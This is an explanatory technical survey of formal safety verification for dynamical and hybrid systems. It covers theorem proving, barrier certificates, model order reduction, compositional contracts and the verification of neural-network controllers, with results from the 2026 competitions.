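A good invariant can make switching much easier to handle. HHLPy's developers verified a water tank whose controller sets a valve once per time unit. Depending on the valve, the level rises by 10 per time unit or falls by 8 or 10. They proved that the level always stays between 190 and 1,100, however often the valve switches. For example, the level is at most 1,090 whenever a filling period begins, so it is at most 1,100 when the period ends. This argument applies to every period, so the proof doesn't have to list switching sequences. No single invariant worked for all three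 rates, so the developers had to write one for each. HHLPy then produced more than 690 proof obligations and solved them all automatically.

### Real arithmetic

Once the proof rules have dealt with the differential equations, formulas about real numbers remain, such as "for all x, x² + bx + c > 0". Quantifier elimination replaces such a formula with an equivalent one without x, in this case b² < 4c. This is always possible for polynomials, so a computer can in principle decide every such formula, although reachability itself is undecidable.

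In the worst case, however, the running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables n, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. That expression is 65,536 for n = 4, about 4 billion for n = 5 and about 10³⁸ for n = 7. Many formulas are far easier, including the Robertson identity, which needs only cancellation. But arithmetic does stop proofs in practice. KeYmaera X's developers did not attempt the 2026 power-grid benchmark, which has 15 differential equations, because its dimension is challenging for their arithmetic solvers and they expect to need manual arithmetic proofs.

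Arithmetic also affects how far a proof can be trusted. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the part of KeYmaera X that must be correct for its proofs to be sound has fewer than 2,000 lines of code. But KeYmaera X also relies on the results of Mathematica or Z3, much larger programs, for arithmetic problems. Procedures that justify each result with a proof exist only for low-dimensional problems.

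### Proving that a flowpipe is correct

When no simple invariant is available, a prover can check an enclosure that another tool has computed. A Taylor model, for example, encloses trajectories in a band around a polynomial, and a trajectory can leave the band only by first reaching its edge. The proof therefore assumes that the trajectory has stayed in the band so far, edge included, and uses the differential equations to show that it is strictly inside.

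KeYmaera X has an early version of this method. In the 2026 competition, it took 54 million proof steps to certify a simplified version of the coupled van der Pol oscillators up to time 0.1, with the coupling strength b fixed at 1. Laub-Loomis with W = 0.1 took 23 million steps, also up to time 0.1. At the same rate, van der Pol would need about 3.8 billion steps to reach its full time horizon of 7, and Laub-Loomis would need about 4.6 billion to reach 20. The van der Pol proof also shows only that y₁ and y₂ are never both at or above 2.75 at the same time, which is weaker than what the benchmark requires.

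Qian and Platzer (2026) have since covered the full horizons in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*. They prove that differential dynamic logic can derive every Taylor-model enclosure that passes the usual Picard check with a small margin, so the remaining obstacle is computing time. Their faster checker runs in Lean, a general-purpose proof assistant, and uses verified floating-point arithmetic instead of quantifier elimination, but it relies on Lean's compiled code running correctly.

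The Lean checker certified the van der Pol system with b = 1 up to time 7 in 399 seconds. For Laub-Loomis up to time 20, it took 31 seconds with W = 0.01, 138 with W = 0.05 and 586 with W = 0.1. Checking an enclosure thus takes longer as the initial set grows, unlike checking a simple invariant. On the mildest Robertson setting, Qian and Platzer's KeYmaera X version took 459 seconds to check the first 10 of 10,001 time steps, while the Lean version checked all 10,001 in 103 seconds.

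All eight enclosures that passed came from Ariadne. The checker rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach, including three Laub-Loomis runs with JuliaReach's 2026 competition settings. A rejected enclosure may still contain every trajectory, but Qian and Platzer then found enclosures from both tools that do not. For dx/dt = x² with x(0) = 1, the exact value at time 1/8 is 8/7, and JuliaReach's upper bound was too low by about 0.0000018. On a similar problem, Flow* returned "safe" although a trajectory crossed the safety limit. These errors are tiny, but both tools' fast results come from software with known soundness bugs.

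### Barrier certificates

Wooding, Horbanov and Lavaei (2024), in *PRoTECT*, require a barrier certificate B to meet three conditions:

- B ≤ γ at every initial state.
- B ≥ λ at every unsafe state, where λ is greater than γ.
- dB/dt ≤ 0 along every trajectory.

B starts at or below γ and never increases, so it can never reach λ.

Consider a spring with friction, dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x − y, that starts anywhere in the circle x² + y² ≤ 1. The unsafe states are those with x ≥ 2. The function B = x² + y² is at most 1 at the start and at least 4 in the unsafe region. Its rate of change is

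dB/dt = 2xy + 2y(−x − y) = −2y²,

which is never positive, so the spring is safe forever.

For larger systems, a program has to search for B. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the system may still be safe if the program finds no B. The third condition has to hold only in a region the user chooses, and the proof covers trajectories only while they stay in that region.

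### Sums of squares

Each condition requires some polynomial to be nonnegative on a given set. Checking this is hard in general, but a sum of squares can never be negative. For the spring, −dB/dt = 2y² is already a square. The condition on the unsafe region follows from

x² + y² − 4 = (x − 2)² + y² + 4(x − 2),

because the last term is nonnegative when x ≥ 2. The factor 4 is a multiplier, which in general can itself be a sum of squares.

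To find such expressions, the program writes a polynomial p as zᵀQz, where z lists all products of the variables with degree up to half that of p. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some symmetric matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues satisfies this equation. Finding such a Q is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem.

Q grows quickly with the number of variables. For a polynomial of degree 4 in n variables, it has C(n + 2, 2) rows:

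| Variables | Rows of Q | Independent entries |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 36 | 666 |
| 12 | 91 | 4,186 |
| 50 | 1,326 | 879,801 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 13,268,976 |

Degree 4 is not unusually high. The van der Pol equations contain the cubic term x²y, so even a quadratic B has a rate of change of degree 4.

Solving for Q takes far more memory than storing it. Each coefficient of p gives one equation, and a standard solver uses a matrix with one row and one column per equation. This matrix takes about 26 megabytes for 12 variables (1,820 equations) and would take about 170 terabytes for 100 variables (4,598,126 equations). *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (Ahmadi and Majumdar, 2017) puts the practical limit for degrees 4 and 6 at "a handful or a dozen variables" unless the problem has special structure, such as sparsity or symmetry.

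Here n counts all the state variables, because dB/dt ≤ 0 has to hold throughout a region of the state space. Unlike with Taylor models, knowing most of the starting values exactly does not shrink the problem. But a larger initial set does not enlarge Q.

### PRoTECT in 2026

PRoTECT searches for polynomial certificates this way and can try several degrees in parallel. In 2024 tests by Wooding and colleagues, run without parallelism, it took 1.3 seconds for a system with four variables, 17 seconds for six and 172 seconds for eight. Each pair of added variables multiplied the time by at least ten.

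PRoTECT first entered the nonlinear competition in 2026 and handled two of the seven benchmarks. One was Laub-Loomis, which took 4.4 seconds for each of the three initial sets.

The other was the coupled van der Pol oscillators, which took 338 seconds. PRoTECT's developers extended the tool to handle the unknown coupling strength and to let B depend on time as well as the state. The certificate covers the required 7 time units, but the solver was numerically unstable, and the certificate is valid only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, so a condition that should hold exactly might fail by a tiny amount somewhere. For a strict proof, another program would have to check the certificate in exact arithmetic or show that its safety margins are larger than the numerical error.

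PRoTECT could not run the other five benchmarks. It cannot handle cosines, mode switches or algebraic equations, and a barrier certificate cannot measure the final width of a set, which the Robertson benchmark requires.

### Cheaper certificates

Ahmadi and Majumdar's two methods, DSOS and SDSOS, replace the condition on Q's eigenvalues with stricter ones that are easier to check. DSOS requires each diagonal entry of Q to be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, which turns the search into a linear program. SDSOS allows rescaling the variables first, which leads to a second-order cone program, harder than a linear program but easier than a semidefinite one.

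The polynomial x² + 4xy + 5y² is SDSOS but not DSOS. It equals (x + 2y)² + y², so it is a sum of squares. DSOS allows only squares of single terms and of equally weighted sums or differences, such as (x + y)². Getting 4xy from these takes at least 2(x + y)², which contains 2x², but the polynomial has only x². SDSOS also allows unequal weights, so it can use (x + 2y)².

Any certificate that these methods find is also a valid sum-of-squares certificate, but they can miss some that the full method would find. *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (2019) describes linear and second-order cone programs as significantly faster to solve than semidefinite ones. But Q is the same size as in the full method, so it still grows with the number of variables. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) lists SDSOS as future work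 for reaching higher dimensions.

Neural networks can also represent B, without a fixed polynomial form. FOSSIL trains a network on sampled states and then uses a solver to search for a state that violates the conditions. If the solver finds one, FOSSIL adds it to the training data and retrains the network. The final check covers every state in the region, so the guarantee is not statistical, but the loop may never end.

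In the tests by Wooding and colleagues, FOSSIL took 27.5 seconds with four variables, which was slower than PRoTECT, but it was faster than PRoTECT with six and eight variables, at 11.6 and 21.3 seconds. In *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, Ren and Zhao (2026) ran FOSSIL's successor, FOSSIL 2.0, on 1,000 polynomial systems with two to five variables. Its success rate fell from 95% with two variables to 24% with five, and its average time rose from 1.3 to 35 seconds. They attribute the decline to the solver's search being difficult in higher dimensions.

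PENBMI, a conventional solver that searches for the polynomial and its multipliers together, fell from 55% to 27%. Ren and Zhao built every test system around a known certificate, so these failures came from the search rather than from unsafe systems.

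## Can a large system be verified through a smaller model or in parts?

Barrier certificates become impractical beyond about a dozen variables, and Taylor models slow down as the number of uncertain dimensions grows. For a larger system, an engineer can look for a smaller model that behaves almost the same, or prove something about each part and combine the results. Both approaches leave out some of the connections between variables, and a sound proof has to account for the missing ones.

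### Balanced truncation

Model order reduction replaces a system with one that has fewer state variables but gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. It suits systems like the clamped beam, which has 2,000 state variables but only one input, a load, and one output, a measured velocity.

The standard method for stable linear systems is balanced truncation, which Bruce Moore published in 1981. It ranks directions in the state space by how strongly the inputs can excite them and how strongly they affect the outputs. For the system dx/dt = Ax + Bu with outputs y = Cx, two matrices called Gramians measure these effects. They solve the equations

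AW_c + W_cAᵀ + BBᵀ = 0 and AᵀW_o + W_oA + CᵀC = 0.

The square roots of the eigenvalues of W_cW_o are the Hankel singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ. In suitable coordinates, both Gramians equal the diagonal matrix of these values. The method then keeps the first r variables and deletes the rest.

Schröder and Voigt (2020), in *Balanced Truncation Model Reduction with A Priori Error Bounds for LTI Systems*, give the well-known error bound for a system that starts at zero:

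‖y − y_r‖ ≤ 2(σᵣ₊₁ + … + σₙ)‖u‖.

y_r is the output of the reduced model, and ‖u‖ is the square root of the integral of u² over all time. The bound is twice the sum of the discarded singular values, multiplied by ‖u‖.

A small system shows how this works:

dx₁/dt = −5x₁ − 3x₂ + 3u, dx₂/dt = −3x₁ − 5x₂ + u, y = 3x₁ + x₂.

The system is already balanced, and both Gramians are diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.1. Deleting x₂ leaves dx₁/dt = −5x₁ + 3u and y_r = 3x₁, with an error of at most 2 × 0.1 × ‖u‖ = 0.2‖u‖. The factor 0.2 cannot be reduced for this system, because if u stays at 1 for a long time, the full system's output settles at 2 and the reduced model's at 1.8.

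### Why this bound does not prove safety

The bound limits the error accumulated over time, but a safety property has to hold at every moment. An error of 1 that lasts 0.0001 time units has a norm of only 0.01, yet it could hide a collision. In the example, an input that stays between −1 and 1 but changes sign at the worst moments can make the two outputs differ by 0.35. The bound also grows with the time horizon if the input never decays, because an input that stays at 1 for T time units has a norm of √T.

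The formula also assumes a zero initial state, so it can be wrong for other initial states. Suppose the example starts at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 with no input. The full system's output starts at 1, but the reduced model omits x₂, so its output is always 0. Because u is zero, the formula would wrongly give an error of zero.

Schröder and Voigt remove this assumption by subtracting a decaying copy of the initial state, x₀e^(−αt), from the trajectory. The remaining trajectory starts at zero, and the initial state acts as an extra input. Their error bounds therefore include a term for the size of the initial state. However, they assume that the possible initial states span only a few directions, and the bounds still cover only the accumulated error.

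### Bounds that hold at every moment

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems*, bound the error of each output at each moment. They treat the errors from the inputs and from the initial state separately and add the two bounds. If the reduced model keeps k variables, the error from the inputs is at most

2[(2k + 1)σₖ₊₁ + (2k + 3)σₖ₊₂ + … + (2n − 1)σₙ] × max|u|.

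For the two-variable example, the bound is 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, while the true worst case is 0.35. With 1,000 variables, the bound multiplies the last singular value by almost 4,000, so it is useful only if the discarded values are tiny.

Tran and colleagues bound the error from the initial state using the fact that, without inputs, the state of a balanced system never moves further from the origin. This bound is quick to compute but loose. For the start at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it gives about 4.4, although the true error never exceeds 1. The printed theorem also mistakenly multiplies the size of the initial state by the squared length of a vector of output coefficients. The proof gives the length itself, so the printed bound is too small when that length is below 1. Solving an optimization problem gives a tighter bound, but the computation ran out of time on the two largest models.

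The total error then becomes a safety margin. If the output must stay below 45 and the error is at most 1.3, the reduced model's output must stay below 43.7. Tran and colleagues used SpaceEx to compute the reduced model's reachable set over 20 seconds. The models below have no switching, and their inputs can vary within given ranges:

| Model | State variables | Uncertain initial values | Reduced to | Error bound from theory | Error bound using optimization or simulation | Time, full model | Time, reduced model |
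|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 48 | 11 | 6 | 0.28 | 0.012 | 893 s | 44 s |
| Partial differential equation | 84 | 20 | 6 | 0.89 | 0.033 | over 2 hours | 402 s |
| Space station module | 270 | 270 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.00028 to 0.00044 | over 2 hours | 85 s |
| "FOM" test model | 1,006 | 800 | 10 | 3.5 | not given | over 2 hours | 83 s |

Analyzing the reduced model saves a lot of time, but the result is useful only if the error is small compared with the safety limit. For the building, the output must stay below 0.008 and the error bound is 0.012, so the reduced model could prove safety only if its output stayed below −0.004. The FOM model is a better case because its limit is much higher, at 45.

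For the space station module, one output must stay within 0.0005 of zero, and the theoretical error bound of 1.7 is 3,400 times that limit. Tran and colleagues instead estimated the error due to the inputs by simulation. The reduced model stayed within the limits tightened by this estimate, so they concluded that the full model is safe. That conclusion depends on the accuracy of the simulation, whose numerical error they did not bound. They suggest enlarging simulated bounds by an assumed percentage.

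Reduction also preserves only the outputs. Althoff points out that every voltage and frequency in a large power network has to stay within limits, so nearly every variable would have to be an output. Krylov methods can recover the whole state and now handle much larger linear systems, so this kind of reduction is less necessary.

Switching raises a similar difficulty because every variable in a guard would also have to be an output, which Tran and colleagues propose as future work. They reduced a model of two synchronised motors from eight variables to five, but that model switches modes at fixed times and its state restarts from a known set at each switch.

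### Reducing nonlinear systems

Nonlinear systems have more to gain from reduction, because tools for them reach far fewer variables. But good error bounds are harder to find.

*Nonlinear balanced truncation model reduction through scalable Taylor series* (Corbin and Kramer, 2026) replaces the Gramians with two energy functions. One gives the least input energy needed to reach a state, and the other gives the output energy the state produces. With these functions, the reduced model can follow a curved surface in the state space instead of a flat one. In earlier work, Corbin and Kramer computed Taylor series for these functions in models with up to 1,080 variables.

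A quadratic transformation helped reduce a six-variable model of a bending beam. When the beam swings sideways, its tip also moves slightly lengthwise. The quadratic transformation kept this lengthwise motion, which reduction onto a flat surface lost completely. The gain was small for a double pendulum reduced from four variables to two, where the error in the tip's horizontal position fell from 0.284 to 0.267.

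The curved coordinates are valid only near the origin. Farther away, two different states can have the same coordinates. The method also requires the inputs to affect every variable and every variable to affect the outputs, which excludes systems with redundant variables, where reduction is most useful. For the beam, Corbin and Kramer had to add artificial inputs and outputs. They measured the errors in these examples by simulation, but verification needs an error bound that covers every allowed input and initial state.

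Ouchdiri, Maghenem and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Reachable Sets for Nonlinear Reaction–Diffusion Systems*, aim for such a bound. Their equations describe a substance that spreads along a line while it reacts. They divide the line into 100 points, simulate the system for sample values of the unknown parameters, and find a few concentration profiles whose combinations best reproduce the results. They then use CORA to analyse how the weights of these profiles change. With two unknown parameters, no switching and a time horizon of 1, the analysis took 186 seconds for a model with two profiles and 700 seconds for one with six.

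They prove that the total error is bounded, and they report a reduction error of 0.00073 for the two-profile model. This figure does not seem to come from their theorem, because putting the example's constants into the theorem's formula gives a bound of at least 10, for a concentration that always lies between 0 and 1. The reported error is probably an estimate. If so, CORA's enclosure is sound for the reduced model but has not been proven sound for the original.

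Other researchers build reduced models from measurements. *Model Order Reduction from Data with Certification* (2025) does this for linear systems, with a guaranteed limit on the distance between the outputs of the full and reduced models. *Data-Driven Model Order Reduction of Nonlinear Systems with Noisy Data* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for nonlinear systems. In one example, it reduces 20 variables to one, and the outputs stay within the guaranteed distance in all 50 simulation runs.

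### Proving the parts separately

Assume-guarantee reasoning keeps all the variables but divides them into components. Each component has a contract, which specifies assumptions about its inputs and the guarantees its behaviour must meet when those assumptions hold. If every component meets its contract, and its neighbours' guarantees imply its assumptions, the whole system should be safe.

Verifying a large system in parts can greatly reduce the computation. For a system with 100 variables, a sum-of-squares certificate of degree 4 needs a matrix with 5,151 rows. If the system splits into 20 components, each with five variables of its own and two from its neighbours, the same method needs 20 matrices with 36 rows each.

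Consider the pair

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = −2x₂ + x₁,

where both variables start between −1 and 1. Assume that |x₂| ≤ 1. When x₁ reaches 1, its rate of change is at most −2 + 1 = −1, so it moves back inside. At −1 the rate is at least 1, so it also moves back. This guarantees |x₁| ≤ 1. By symmetry, assuming |x₁| ≤ 1 guarantees |x₂| ≤ 1.

Although each bound depends on the other, the argument is not circular, because it moves forward in time. In ordinary logic, "A implies B" and "B implies A" prove neither A nor B. Here, suppose the state eventually leaves the square, and let T be the last moment up to which both bounds have held. At T, at least one variable is at its limit, say x₁ = 1. Since |x₂| ≤ 1 still holds at T, x₁ is decreasing at a rate of at least 1, so x₁ stays within its bound for a short time afterwards. The same is true of x₂ if it is also at a limit. Both bounds therefore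 hold beyond T, which contradicts the choice of T.

*Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) uses a similar argument for more general contracts. The proof finds a fixed time δ such that if all guarantees hold during one interval of length δ, they also hold during the next. The length must be fixed because ever shorter intervals might never add up to more than some finite time.

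*A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns that circular contracts can fail for equations whose rates can change infinitely steeply with the variables. For example, take dx₁/dt = √|x₂| and dx₂/dt = √|x₁|, with both variables starting at 0. If either variable stays at 0, so does the other, so both contracts hold. But x₁ = x₂ = t²/4 also solves the equations, so both variables can grow without limit. They can leave 0 together because the square root is infinitely steep there.

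### When separate bounds fail

Now consider the pair

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂ − 2x₁.

The whole system is stable. The squared distance from the origin, x₁² + x₂², changes at the rate

2x₁(−x₁ + 2x₂) + 2x₂(−x₂ − 2x₁) = −2(x₁² + x₂²),

so the distance shrinks as e^(−t). If both variables start between −1 and 1, the state never gets further than √2 from the origin.

However, no pair of separate bounds |x₁| ≤ a and |x₂| ≤ b can prove this. To keep x₁ from exceeding a when x₂ = b, we need −a + 2b ≤ 0, so a ≥ 2b. To keep x₂ from exceeding b when x₁ = −a, we need −b + 2a ≤ 0, so b ≥ 2a. Together these require a ≥ 4a, which is impossible unless both bounds are zero. For the earlier pair, the conditions were only 2a ≥ b and 2b ≥ a.

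Letting the bounds grow with time does not help much. They start at 1 and grow as e^t, so they reach 148 after five time units, when the true state is within 0.01 of the origin.

The separate bounds fail because they allow x₂ to stay at its maximum while x₁ is large. In the real system, a large x₁ quickly pushes x₂ down. The terms 4x₁x₂ and −4x₁x₂ cancel in the calculation for the whole system, but this cancellation is lost in a contract that contains only the range of each variable. An engineer must keep the two variables in the same component or write a contract that also covers what they exchange. Contracts therefore work best when the system is divided into components where the connections are weak.

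### A power grid with 14 buses

The power-grid benchmark in the 2026 nonlinear competition shows a compromise between analysing the whole system and analysing its parts. It models a standard test network with 14 buses, the connection points where generators, lines and consumers meet. Five generators have three state variables each, for angle, speed and mechanical power, which gives 15 differential equations. Another 27 variables describe the voltages and their phase angles, and 27 algebraic equations determine these from the generators' state at each moment.

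All 15 state variables start in small ranges, for example within 0.01 radians of a known angle. After 0.1 seconds, a fault cuts the power at one bus for 0.03 seconds. Tools must show that within five seconds all possible states have returned to the initial set. The equations change when the fault starts and ends, but these times are known, so a tool can run three analyses one after another without computing intersections with guards.

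Geretti and colleagues report that only CORA solved the benchmark, in 299 seconds. CORA's developers used linearization, and divided the grid into two subsystems only to bound the linearization error. They ran the rest of the analysis on the full grid, because analysing the subsystems separately would have lost information about how they affect each other and produced a large over-approximation. Ignoring those effects does less harm in the error bound, because it is only a small correction to the linear model. The analysis still needed very detailed sets, with up to 6,000 generators per zonotope.

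CORA was the only tool to succeed, partly because some other tools lack the necessary features. JuliaReach cannot analyse algebraic equations, and Ariadne accepts them only when each one gives an explicit formula for one variable. DynIbex can handle the model, but because of the high dimension it covered only half a second, with reduced uncertainty.

### Who supplies the contracts

In some cases a program can derive the bounds between components itself. Bogomolov and colleagues describe a method by Chen and Sankaranarayanan that analyses each nonlinear subsystem in turn and passes the resulting ranges to the others as uncertain inputs. The user doesn't have to supply contracts, but ranges lose correlations, as in the rotating pair above. Another method uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute exact reachable sets from subsystems, but only if the subsystems are self-contained, which Bogomolov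 and colleagues call a strong assumption.

KeYmaera X can also combine component proofs, using a method developed by Andreas Müller, Stefan Mitsch, André Platzer and others. The user writes a contract of input assumptions and output guarantees for each component and proves separately that each component satisfies its contract. A proof script assembles these proofs into a proof of the whole system if the guarantees of connected components imply each other's assumptions. The contracts can also limit how much a value changes between two messages, which matters when a controller acts on slightly old measurements. This replaces one large proof with several smaller ones, but the user has to find contracts strong enough to support the proofs of neighbouring components and weak enough for each component to satisfy.

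*Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) calls designing contracts "a much harder problem" than using given ones, especially when the contracts are circular. It automates the search for contracts in networks of discrete-time linear systems. The user chooses a family of possible contracts, described by zonotopes with adjustable parameters, and the program looks for parameters and controllers that work together. The method assumes that the subsystems affect one another only weakly.

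For software, *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) looks for an invariant of each component that holds as long as the component's assumption does. In one example, a resource manager must keep its decisions consistent with those of other managers. Because that system moves in discrete steps, the circular argument can advance one step at a time and needs no conditions on how steeply rates change.

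## What changes when a neural network is the controller or the model?

A neural-network controller reads the state of the plant, the physical system it controls, and chooses an action that moves the plant to a new state. Bounding the network and the plant separately loses the connection between them, as it did for the rotating pair in the previous section. When the network is instead the model of the plant, its errors must also be bounded for a proof about the network to apply to the real system.

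### One control step at a time

Most benchmark controllers read the state at fixed intervals, such as every 0.1 seconds, and hold their action constant in between. For each interval, a tool bounds the network's outputs over the current set of states, then computes the plant's flowpipe for all inputs within those bounds. The set of states at the end of the interval becomes the network's next input.

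Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs. If z has the same sign throughout the set of states, the neuron is linear there and causes no error. If z ranges from −1 to 1, the tool can enclose the neuron's output between two lines, such as 0 below and (z + 1)/2 above. Repeating this through the layers gives linear functions of the state that bound each action. The tool can tighten these bounds by treating z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases, but k neurons whose z can take either sign can produce 2ᵏ cases. Narrower sets of states leave fewer such neurons.

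The bounds on the controller's output should depend on the state. Suppose the plant is dx/dt = u, and the controller sets u = −x and holds it for half a second. Each step then takes a state x₀ to x₀ − 0.5x₀ = 0.5x₀, so if x starts between −1 and 1, the true range halves every step. A tool that keeps only the range of u, from −1 to 1, must also allow for x = 1 with u = 1, which this controller never produces. Its computed range grows to ±1.5 after one step and ±58 after ten, when the true range is about ±0.001.

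Suppose the tool has shown that u stays within 0.1 of −x. The next state is within 0.05 of 0.5x₀, so the range shrinks to ±0.55 and eventually settles at ±0.1. CROWN-Reach inserts such linear bounds into the Taylor models it computes for the plant. CORA instead passes polynomial zonotopes through the network, so the state and the action can share factors.

### The 2026 results

Four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax, entered the 2026 ARCH-COMP category for neural-network controllers, which has 12 benchmarks. The plants have at most 12 state variables, and Sasaki and colleagues describe the controllers as fairly simple, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The table shows some of the results. None of these plants switches modes, and all except the docking spacecraft have nonlinear equations.

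| Benchmark | State variables | Uncertain dimensions | Time horizon | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 4 | 5 s | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 6 | 3 s | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 4 | 1 s | 20 | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 6 | 5 s | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
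| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 2 | 6 s | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2 | 6 s | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 4 | 40 s | 40 | no proof | no result | no proof |
| CartPole | 4 | 4 | 10 s | 500 | 227 s, smaller initial set | no proof | no result |

The quadrotor must climb to about one metre and stay there. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 subsets and needed almost an hour, even running them in parallel. JuliaReach succeeded only when each of the six uncertain variables had a range 0.008 wide instead of 0.8. Covering the original set with boxes that small would take 100⁶ (a trillion) runs, or about 300,000 years at ten seconds each. CORA's 33-second proof shows that the obstacle is over-approximation error, not the true spread of the reachable states.

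The airplane benchmark also has 12 state variables, but its controller is unsafe. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a violation within seven seconds. A single unsafe trajectory is enough to prove a violation, so this result doesn't show that the tools can enclose all trajectories of such a system.

In the navigation task, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The two controllers have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The developers trained the standard one with ordinary reinforcement learning, and trained the robust one by updating its weights using whole sets of possible states instead of single points. Set-based training cut CORA's verification time by a factor of about 180 and reduced the number of subsets CROWN-Reach needed from 640 to 25. JuliaReach and immrax could verify only the robust controller. The number of neurons therefore predicts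 verification difficulty poorly, and developers can make verification easier by changing the training method.

Robustness in training does not guarantee safety. The double pendulum's second controller, labelled "more robust", violates its specification, although that specification also sets tighter limits than the first controller's.

### Docking, CartPole and the timing of control

No tool has solved the docking benchmark, although its plant is linear and has only four variables. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches its target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The initial set also comes close to the limit. At the nearest corner, the fastest starting speed is about 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach proved the benchmark safe when the range of each initial velocity was halved.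 But CORA's computed set grew explosively while simulated trajectories looked stable, so approximation errors in the control loop must also contribute.

In CartPole, a neural network balances a pole on a moving cart. It acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so a tool must pass sets through the network 500 times, and each pass can add error. After eight seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all be within 0.001 of zero. CORA succeeded only when the initial set was shrunk to 40% of its width in each direction, which leaves about 2.6% of its volume.

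Whether a controller reads the state continuously or at intervals can change the verification result. immrax assumes continuous reading. On the single pendulum, the other three tools proved the controller safe when it read the state at intervals, but immrax found that the same network violates the specification under continuous feedback. immrax verified cruise control in 0.12 seconds and two versions of a cart with a rotating weight in about 0.04 seconds each. For attitude control, the report's text says that immrax verified the benchmark, but its table lists a violation.

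The aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, VerticalCAS, adds discrete choices. It switches among nine networks according to the previous advice to the pilot. The pilot can often choose among three accelerations, and three choices at each of ten steps would give 59,049 sequences. The tools avoided checking them all by fixing the pilot's choice as either always the middle acceleration or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together, so their proofs do not cover mixed choices.

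The benchmarks and nearly all the verdicts were the same as in 2025. The main change was in speed, with JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14.

### Much larger networks in isolation

Tools can analyse far larger networks when there is no plant. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on tasks such as proving that small changes to an image never change its classification. The largest network, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, whereas the docking controller has about 68,000 parameters.

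Tools in the competition solved many problems on networks with millions of parameters, although a network's appearance there does not mean that tools can verify it. On two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 160 of 200 problems, with 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples. It also solved 20 of 21 problems on image-generating networks with 500,000 to 68 million parameters. Those networks have only five uncertain inputs, so a large network, like a large plant, can have few uncertain dimensions.

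The closed-loop benchmarks are much smaller than those in VNN-COMP, but CROWN-Reach builds on α,β-CROWN, so a weaker method for analysing networks does not explain the difference. A VNN-COMP problem involves one pass through a network, whereas in a control loop every output affects the next input, and a tool that splits the initial set has to follow each piece through all the remaining steps.

Writing a competitive verifier has also become easier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It came second, solving 3,108 problems in the main track compared with the winner's 3,164. The competition does not yet require tools to supply proofs that another program can check.

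### Neural differential equations

A network can also replace the plant's equations. In a neural differential equation, dx/dt = f(x), f is a trained network. NNV, a tool that Ladner and colleagues describe, can compute reachable sets for such models. After training, f is an exact formula, so a sound flowpipe for it is a proof about the model.

To cover the real system, the tool also needs a bound ε on the error in the rate of change. It can then add an unknown input of size ε to the equations, as in conservative linearization. If f changes by at most L per unit of distance, the true and predicted trajectories differ after time t by at most

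ε(e^(Lt) − 1)/L.

With ε = 0.01 and L = 2, the error bound is 0.03 after one time unit but 110 after five. Contracting systems allow much tighter bounds. In either case, the bound ε must hold at every state the system can visit, and a small average error on test data does not establish that it does.

One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a small ReLU network trained to approximate the dynamics of a quadrotor moving in a plane, so that tools can check the controller, the dynamics and a stability certificate together as one network. A proof would show only that the controller stabilises the approximating network. Extending it to the quadrotor would need a bound on the approximation error.

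### Safety in a latent space

Some robots have no list of physical state variables. Instead, their world model turns camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers that the model learns to use for prediction, and predicts how each action changes that state. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) apply Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to such latent states in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They train a classifier to recognise latent states that show a failure, such as spilled sweets, and use its score in place of the distance to the unsafe region. As before, a negative value V means failure is unavoidable, but here V averages over any randomness in the model's predictions instead of assuming the worst disturbance. A safety filter checks V for each proposed action and switches to a safer one when V gets too low.

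The latent state had 544 dimensions in simulation and 98,304 on a real robot arm (256 image patches with 384 numbers each). Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning and do not enclose all trajectories, so these figures are not comparable with the 125,000 variables of the heat model. Because V is an average, even an exact solution would not cover the worst case when the predictions are random.

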